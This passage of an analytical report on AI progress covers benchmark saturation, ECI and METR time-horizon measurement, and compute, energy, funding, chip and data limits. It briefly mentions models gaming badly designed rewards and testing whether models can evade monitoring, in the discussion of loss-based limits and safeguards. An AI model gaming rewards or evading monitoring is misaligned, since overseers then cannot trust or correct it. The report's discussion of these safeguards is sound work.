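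Kaplan was responding to a proposal in Pachocki's post. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that none of them will cross until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. The agreement would name a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble). He thinks AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as early as 2027, and he doubts that safety research would keep up.

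A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan warns that it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score in unwanted ways. Lorica notes that companies could also use the wait to find better training methods. And they could manipulate the measure. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens zero probability.

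Ivanov also estimates how much progress would slow if loss could fall no further. Among his 19 models, capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best openly available models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the rate of progress. By the same estimate, pretraining still accounts for a large share of the improvement in newer models.

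Kaplan would rather combine several safeguards, including measuring the abilities of finished models, testing whether models can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, and placing outside auditors inside companies. He also suggests that a company wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations of training compute, and many used much less. Grok 4 used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ in 2025, so a company can stay among the leaders without setting records for training compute.

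### How closely this resembles the chip industry

AI developers' turn to reinforcement learning looks like the chip industry's change of techniques when clock speeds stopped rising. But engineers never overcame the leaking current that had stalled clock speeds, whereas nobody found a comparable barrier in pretraining. Developers neglected pretraining while reinforcement learning offered more improvement for the money, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling again once the company had new methods and more chips. AI developers can return to an old technique when it becomes the better investment, which makes continued progress more likely.

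Reinforcement learning resembles multicore chips more closely in who benefits. Multicore chips mostly helped people whose work could be divided among the cores, and reinforcement learning helps most with work that a computer can check. Capability at other work may depend more on pretraining. If so, the stall of 2023 to 2025 mattered more for that work than the scores of reasoning models suggest.

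Reinforcement learning depends on pretraining because it starts from a pretrained model, and both need large numbers of the same chips. Similarly, the chip industry could turn to extra cores and specialised processors only because manufacturers kept fitting more transistors on a chip, and changing techniques worked for as long as transistor counts grew.

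## Whether measured capabilities are still rising

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so the best evidence on whether AI is still improving comes from tests of finished models. Those tests show rapid improvement up to late 2026 and no plateau. But the measured rate of improvement varies between tests, and models do much worse at everyday work inside AI companies than their test scores suggest.

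### How a test runs out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch AI released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI later corrected errors in many FrontierMath problems and reduced this tier to 43. According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the model scored 98% on the corrected set, solving all but one problem.

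Top scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, rose from near zero to a claimed 99.9% in six months. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 0.5% for the best model at the release in March 2026 and 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July. OpenAI reported the 99.9% score for GPT-6 Astra in September, using a set-up with its own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The same model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up.

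A test is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it can't be used to tell better models apart. FrontierMath Tier 4 has reached that point, while ARC-AGI-3 has reached it only on the more generous set-up. The next model can solve at most one more FrontierMath Tier 4 problem than GPT-6 Astra, however much better it is, so scores will plateau. Mistakes in a test can make scores level off even earlier. For example, if 10% of the official answers are wrong, a mathematician who solves every problem correctly will score 90%.

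New tests have the opposite fault, because two models that both score zero may differ greatly in ability. When a test saturates, researchers write a harder one, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this leaves no common scale on which to plot a long-term trend. The two best-known measures of AI progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, are attempts to solve this problem.

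### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends on overlap between tests. Many models have taken several of the same tests, so a statistical procedure can estimate the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together. In simplified form, the expected score of model $m$ on test $b$ is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty and $a_b$ is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. When an old test saturates, harder ones can still separate the best models, so the index can keep rising.

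The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026 (167 in an earlier edition of the index). Epoch AI found that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year, and it now puts the rate since late 2024 at 14. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI calculates a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index. Neither rate suggests a slowdown, but OpenAI's higher figure isn't good evidence of a further acceleration, because the two rates use different versions of the index and different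 starting dates.

A single score hides differences between subjects. Jaeho Lee also gives separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. An index based only on software tests would have a different leader, and probably a different growth rate.

The points themselves have no natural unit. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The formula then determines what counts as an equal step, but a different formula would make exactly the same predictions. Replace capability $C$ with $K = 2^{C/5}$ and difficulty $D$ with $H = 2^{D/5}$, and the expected score becomes

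$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + (H/K)^{s}}, \qquad s = \frac{5a_b}{\ln 2}$$

Every model's expected score on every test stays the same. But $K$ doubles with every five points of $C$, so a steady gain of 14 points a year in $C$ becomes sevenfold growth a year in $K$. No test result could show whether progress is really linear or exponential.

Even on an agreed scale, the same data can fit more than one trend. METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, based partly on the company's own version of the index. Growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also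 fits the data quite well. The choice of trend affects any forecast, because a jump adds points only once, while faster growth adds more every year.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI ability by the time a person needs to do the same tasks. For the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks. No existing test could cover both GPT-2 and the far more capable models of 2025, so they combined three. The easiest had 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds, and the hardest had research problems on which experts get a full working day.

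Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write this curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $p$ is the model's chance of success and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when $t = h$, so $h$ is its 50% time horizon. With $b = 1$, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

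A model with a 12-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. It may finish such a task in minutes. The figure applies only to tasks like those in METR's collection.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives the main steps in the series. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. The horizon rose to 4 minutes with GPT-4, 40 minutes with o1, 3 hours with GPT-5, and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It grew 180-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 in just under three years, doubling about every 4.7 months.

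Published doubling times differ according to the period and the set of tasks. The original paper had a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the pace might have quickened in 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) calculated 89 days for the period since 2024. On its older set of tasks, the figure for the same period had been 109 days. These differences grow quickly when someone extrapolates them:

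| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 35 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 512 times |
| 109 days | 10 times | About 1,100 times |
| 89 days | 17 times | About 5,100 times |

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones. Changing the tasks was therefore enough to raise projected three-year growth almost fivefold.

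The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises at all. A model that can do the two-minute tasks can nearly do the half-hour ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of this flat stretch between GPT-4 and o1, so the chart probably exaggerates their progress in 2023 and 2024. Outside this range, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed, and the flat stretch doesn't explain the rapid growth since then.

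Another weakness is that METR is running out of long tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, the researchers need tasks that it can do and harder ones that it can't. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours" in 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 was already 5 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so a single success or failure changes the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. A model that solved all five would have no upper limit on its estimated horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the series, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the human times for the rest.

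Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are too unlike real work. In METR's tasks, a computer marks every answer, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely limited and mistakes seldom have consequences. METR lists these differences in its own paper. They are good reasons to doubt that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do half of a programmer's 12-hour jobs, but they affect the trend less directly. If real tasks were ten times harder for AI at every length and in every year, the horizons would all be shorter but the doubling time would be the same.

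### Judgement and longer tasks

On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, which is a fair summary of the whole field. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

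Models did worse when a task called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

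In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a similar trial at Epoch AI, which tested six models on tasks that its own employees do. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports mostly negative user feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

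These results are strong evidence that a high test score does not prove a model can do a job. They are much weaker evidence about the rate of improvement, since a standard that no model meets is like a new test on which every model scores zero. Models scored close to zero on FrontierMath Tier 4 only 14 months before it saturated.

### Horizons on real work

AI companies can measure the rate of progress on real work because they record what their own researchers ask AI to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Google has published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but only for one period.

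In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to estimate that the real horizon at 80% success is about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He then estimates what METR's tests would have shown for the same companies' models, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. These benchmark estimates are about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times the real horizons. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

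Part of the gap comes from that rule of thumb. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that figure instead gives gaps of about 27 and 15 times, which are still large. The newest models are probably better than Mythos Preview, so the true gaps may lie in between.

The two sides may also be counting different people's hours. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers who are new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might work up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates refer to their own specialists, OpenAI might count a job as one hour that METR would count as ten. That alone could reduce Naam's gaps of 41 and 33 to about 4 and 3.

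His claim that real horizons are growing much more slowly than the forecasts is the more important one for the future. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's kind of curve through the success rates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
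| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last figure matches Naam's, although he also adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools. At 80% success, the horizon hardly grew in seven months, which supports his finding. At 50%, it grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, close to the pace on METR's chart. The calculation is crude, especially at 80%, because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group. But it suggests that Naam found slow growth partly because of the success rate he chose.

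An 80% horizon can stay short even while models improve. Suppose 15% of requests fail whatever their length, because the researcher described the task badly or a tool broke. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the model must then succeed on 94% of the rest. With $b = 1$, that limits it to tasks one sixteenth as long as its 50% horizon on sound requests. Without those failures, the limit would be a quarter of that horizon. If 20% of requests fail in this way, the model cannot reach 80% on tasks of any length. Naam adjusts for such failures and maintains that his conclusions survive, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how common they are. They still matter to an employer, because the task has not been done and someone has to notice that.

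Success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run its finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. The overall success rate can therefore change with the mix of tasks, even if the models stay the same. If requests were split evenly between monitoring and coding, the overall rate would be 52%, and if monitoring rose to three quarters, it would be about 66%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of its measured improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate.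 The measurements could also understate improvement, because people tend to delegate harder work once they trust a tool. The most difficult work is still mostly missing from the data. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning between January and August.

### Why chips were easier to measure

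The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the fame of METR's chart to that of Moore's law. But Moore's law is about transistor counts, which anyone with a chip's design can check. A count has no maximum, and it has a true zero, so 2,000 transistors are twice as many as 1,000. Engineers could therefore say how fast transistor counts were growing without first agreeing on what made a chip better.

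Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that to say whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling, people need a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of heating. He thinks no measure of AI capability works this way. A higher score may show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

An imaginary series of models shows how much this matters. Its ECI score rises by exactly 14 points a year, its time horizon doubles with every five points, and it takes one test of difficulty 158 with $a_b = 0.2$:

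| Year | ECI score | Time horizon | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 10 minutes | 0.4% |
| 1 | 144 | 70 minutes | 6% |
| 2 | 158 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 172 | 56 hours | 94% |
| 4 | 186 | 390 hours | 99.6% |

The index rises in a straight line and the horizon grows exponentially. The test score barely moves at first, then jumps, then levels off. All three columns describe the same models, so someone could argue for steady progress, an explosion or a plateau depending on which column they cite.

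Capabilities look different when measured in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. On the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, the six models METR tested had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress at any budget, despite having a time horizon of three hours. The test was unusually hard, though, because the agents started from a program that experts had already improved 78 times.

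Transistor counts were also an imperfect measure of progress, because they didn't reflect the stall in single-processor speed. But the chip industry had the advantage that engineers could compare two processors by timing the same program on both. However fast chips became, the next one could still halve the time, whereas a test score can't go above 100%.

Capability has no unit of measurement, so it is hard to tell a modest slowdown from steady growth. A plateau would be visible on any scale, because new models would stop beating old ones, even on new tests that the old ones had found difficult. Up to late 2026, new models were still beating old ones in mathematics, coding and much of the research work inside OpenAI. The evidence on judgement is too recent to show a trend.

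## How long compute, power, money, data and efficiency can keep growing

AI models have kept improving as developers multiplied the compute, money and electricity they put into them. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and no input can grow at that rate for decades. The limits below mostly fall between 2027 and the mid-2030s, so the analogy holds only if growth continues at a reasonable rate afterwards.

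### A forecast for 2030

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI worked out how large a training run could be by 2030 if compute kept growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concludes that a run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times their estimate for GPT-4, a gap similar to the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The researchers considered each constraint separately:

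| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Power across several sites | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chip production | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Training data | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Delays within and between chips | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

The last row is a limit on how fast training can run. Training processes text in batches, one after another, and each batch takes some minimum time no matter how many chips share the work. This limit is far enough away to ignore for now. The researchers expected power to run short first, then chips.

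The forecast held up well at first. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations in March 2023 gives about $5 \times 10^{26}$ by July 2025, which is what Grok 4 took. At fivefold growth, getting from there to the 2030 figure takes

$$\frac{\ln(2 \times 10^{29} \,/\, 5 \times 10^{26})}{\ln 5} = \frac{\ln 400}{\ln 5} \approx 3.7 \text{ years}$$

That would be the spring of 2029. But Grok 4 is still the largest run Epoch AI lists, and if the record had stayed on trend, it would have reached about $4.5 \times 10^{27}$ by late 2026. Secrecy and the turn to reinforcement learning may each explain some of the gap. If fivefold yearly growth resumes only now, from Grok 4's level, training runs will reach $2 \times 10^{29}$ in the second half of 2030.

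Some of the past growth came from sources that will run out. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical maximum of about nine months around 2027. A developer who trains for longer is stuck with older chips and methods than rivals who start later. Without longer runs, annual growth in training compute falls from fivefold to 3.6-fold, and the 400-fold increase takes 4.7 years.

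The leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the three companies started with a quarter of the stock and grew at OpenAI's rate while the stock kept tripling each year, they would use all of it in less than five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the stock. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant.

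### Money

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the planned capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Tom's Hardware reported an earlier count of $725 billion, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. World output in 2026 is about $123.6 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses figures from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). If spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would match that output in

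$$\frac{\ln(123{,}600 / 725)}{\ln 1.77} \approx 9 \text{ years}$$

Allowing for 5% annual growth in the world economy adds less than a year. Spending would reach a tenth of today's world output in five years, so spending growth has to slow long before 2035.

The companies' own cash is a nearer limit. Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year and their cash from operations by 23%, so spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. The four companies' combined spending did exceed their cash from operations that quarter. Amazon was short by $33.5 billion, Alphabet by $9.1 billion and Meta by $2.1 billion, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report. On Epoch AI's trend, Alphabet would have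 run short in early 2027 and Meta later that year. A fine and a large purchase of inventory contributed to Alphabet's shortfall.

These companies are still very profitable, so they can borrow. With Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of debt in 2027. Alphabet alone has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, which makes a sudden stop in spending less likely. But lenders and shareholders now have more say. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its results, reducing its market value by $500 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The IMF also lists a reassessment of AI's profitability among the risks to the world economy, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping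 up global growth*.

Forecasters expect at least one more year of fast growth in spending. Bank of America's estimate for 2027 is $1.16 trillion, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion is likely. The analysts' consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. That may be too low, given that the four companies' combined guidance for 2026 was about $640 billion in January and had risen by nearly $100 billion by October. Constant spending is still plausible, but it wouldn't stop compute from growing. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a company with a fixed budget could still buy 41% more each year.

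AI developers' own spending is growing even faster, from a lower base. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars a year in early 2029. The company can't quadruple its spending many more times, though a case study listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concludes that financing is unlikely to be its immediate obstacle.

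### Electricity and building time

To estimate how much power a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would need, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model of 2024 that trained on 16,000 chips with a power demand of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But the researchers expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long:

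$$27 \text{ MW} \times \frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 6 \text{ GW}$$

That is more than the 5 gigawatts that Epoch AI later estimated for all AI data centres in the United States combined, but only about 1% of what American power stations generate on average.

The largest sites now have about 1 gigawatt of power, and the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. On that trend, a single site would have 6 gigawatts by about the end of 2028. The record rises in jumps, though, and Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, expects no site to have much more computing capacity than the current leader, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, until the second half of 2027. If the ten-month doubling somehow continued, one site would need all the electricity in the United States by about 2034.

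Chips have improved more slowly than demand for computing has grown. Between 2019 and 2025, the leading AI supercomputers used 1.6 times as many chips each year, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Total performance grew about 2.5-fold a year, and power use doubled each year. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

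Companies can afford the power stations. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that power for a training run in 2030 would cost about 40% as much as the chips. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and the United States added 250 gigawatts of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. New transmission lines take longer, about ten years, and new power stations have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. A developer can avoid part of the wait by building generators next to the data centre or by spreading a run over several sites. Spreading a run is technically manageable because the sites need to exchange results only after each batch, and the signal delay for an exchange is about a tenth of a second even around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre.

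Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that longer lead times will slow the growth of compute even if each project succeeds. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about six months, building a very large data centre takes two or three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors will want to see what one cluster earns before they pay for another ten times as large, and they will have to wait longer each time. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth about $15 billion and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, or about 2035 with the extra delays.

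The mechanism is believable, but it hasn't slowed OpenAI yet. The company's compute spending is now growing about threefold a year, and Epoch AI (2025) found that builders can finish gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Microsoft, however, cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, while its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. That looks like a construction limit, though a small one so far.

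### Memory, factories and the limits of the transistor

An AI chip needs processor silicon, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a complex package that joins them. In 2024 the memory and packaging were harder to get than the silicon. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's processors, planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and one analyst firm expected HBM production to grow by 45% a year until 2028. Micron, one of the three main HBM makers, said in December 2025 that it had sold its entire supply for 2026.

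Memory growth of 45% a year is far below the 150% annual growth in new AI computing capacity. If both rates continued, each unit of memory would have to serve about 1.7 times as much computation as the year before. Designers can offset some of this by using less precise numbers and models that move less data, but probably not for many years in a row, so either memory makers will have to expand faster or computing capacity will grow more slowly.

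Chip manufacturing capacity will become scarcer later. NVIDIA's main AI chips took only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for the manufacturing process they use in 2024, so AI chip production could grow much faster than total capacity by taking capacity from phones and computers. Epoch AI expected leading-edge capacity to grow by 5–20% a year. If it grows by 10% a year and AI chip production doubles every year, AI chips will take all of the capacity by 2029. If AI chip production grows by 60% a year instead, they will take all of it by 2032. After that, AI chip production can grow only as fast as the industry builds factories.

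Chips can still become more energy-efficient, up to a limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the least energy a processor could use to switch its transistors, send signals along its wires and cover leakage. By their central estimate, the best possible processor with today's CMOS circuits would do about 200 times as much arithmetic per unit of energy as the processors of that time. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, the industry would reach that limit around 2039. At 28% a year, the average between 2010 and 2024, it would take until the mid-2040s. Another kind of device could go further, and chipmakers have changed techniques before, but nobody can predict when one will be ready.

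New generations of transistors are also arriving more slowly. Intel's 10-nanometre process was due around 2016 but didn't reach high-volume production until 2019. TSMC took two years to go from 7 to 5 nanometres, more than another two and a half to reach 3, and about another three to reach 2. These delays make the later dates for reaching the physical limit more likely.

### Text and its substitutes

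In 2024 the largest known training datasets had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web had about 500 trillion after removing duplicates. Its estimates ranged from 100 trillion for existing collections to 3,000 trillion with private text included. Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters and tokens should grow in proportion, so 30 times the data allows about 900 times the compute. Using the whole indexed web once would support a training run of about $8 \times 10^{28}$ operations. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, that is enough data until the autumn of 2028.

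*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that text will run out sooner because many developers now train sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. It suggests that such a model may do best with 240 tokens for each parameter in use, instead of Chinchilla's 20. With compute $C = 6ND$ and $D = 240N$, the number of tokens needed is

$$D = \sqrt{40\,C}$$

At 240 tokens per parameter, a run of $4 \times 10^{27}$ operations needs 400 trillion tokens, and the whole indexed web has enough text for a run of only about $6 \times 10^{27}$. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, a company would reach that size in early 2027. The ratio of 240 is extrapolated from smaller models, but even half of it would bring the date forward by about a year.

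Repeating the data recovers most of the loss. The post cites research finding that training on the same text up to about five times did little harm. Five passes through 500 trillion tokens would support a run of about $1.6 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, close to the 2030 forecast. However, that assumes developers use all the text on the web, including much that they now discard because it makes models worse.

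Images, video and audio might triple the amount of useful data. Counting these and repeated use of the same data, the 2024 study estimated that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be available by 2030. Models can also write training text for other models, and reinforcement learning needs checkable tasks more than documents. Neither helps much in subjects where a model's work is hard to check, so a shortage of human text would probably make progress more uneven across subjects before it stopped progress altogether.

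### Algorithmic efficiency

If better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given result, AI can improve even when compute grows slowly. Estimates of this efficiency gain range from threefold to 60-fold a year, mainly because researchers measure different things.

The lowest figure, a gain of 2.8 times a year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months among models from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year, using scores on many tests and the statistical method behind the ECI. A higher figure is reasonable because test scores also reflect what models gain after pretraining.

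Aaron Scher's estimates of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), instead measure how quickly later developers reduce the compute needed to match a model that was once the best. A later developer knows that the result is possible and can often train on the earlier model's answers. Suppose a company trains a large model with $10^{26}$ operations, then uses that model's output to train an equally good small one with $10^{25}$. The small model looks ten times as efficient, but it couldn't have existed without the large one, and training both took $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

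| Annual gain | Measured by | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Loss on text | 27 times |
| 6 times | Scores on many tests | About 200 times |
| 16 times | Cost of matching an earlier model | About 4,000 times |
| 60 times | Cost of matching an earlier model | About 200,000 times |

The two higher figures are useful for predicting when many companies will have today's best capabilities. Threefold or sixfold is a better guide to the leading developers' next models, because those developers have no better model to copy. How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. Epoch AI finds that the cost of using a model at a fixed level has fallen by 9 to 900 times a year.

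Nobody has calculated a physical limit for algorithms like the one for chips, but the human brain gives a rough target. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a 100,000-fold gap in learning efficiency between AI and the brain. Threefold gains each year would close it in 10 to 11 years, and sixfold gains would close it in about six. The brain shows that such efficiency is possible, but AI researchers may progress toward it unevenly or never reach it.

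Algorithmic progress might also slow if compute stopped growing, because researchers need compute for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, argues that there is a good chance automated researchers could speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. But past gains all came while compute was growing quickly, so the historical rates don't show how fast algorithms would improve without that growth.

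### Pauses and pacing

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that every input could keep growing until 2030. It lists tight regulation, nervous investors, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons why that growth might not continue. Developers can also choose to slow down.

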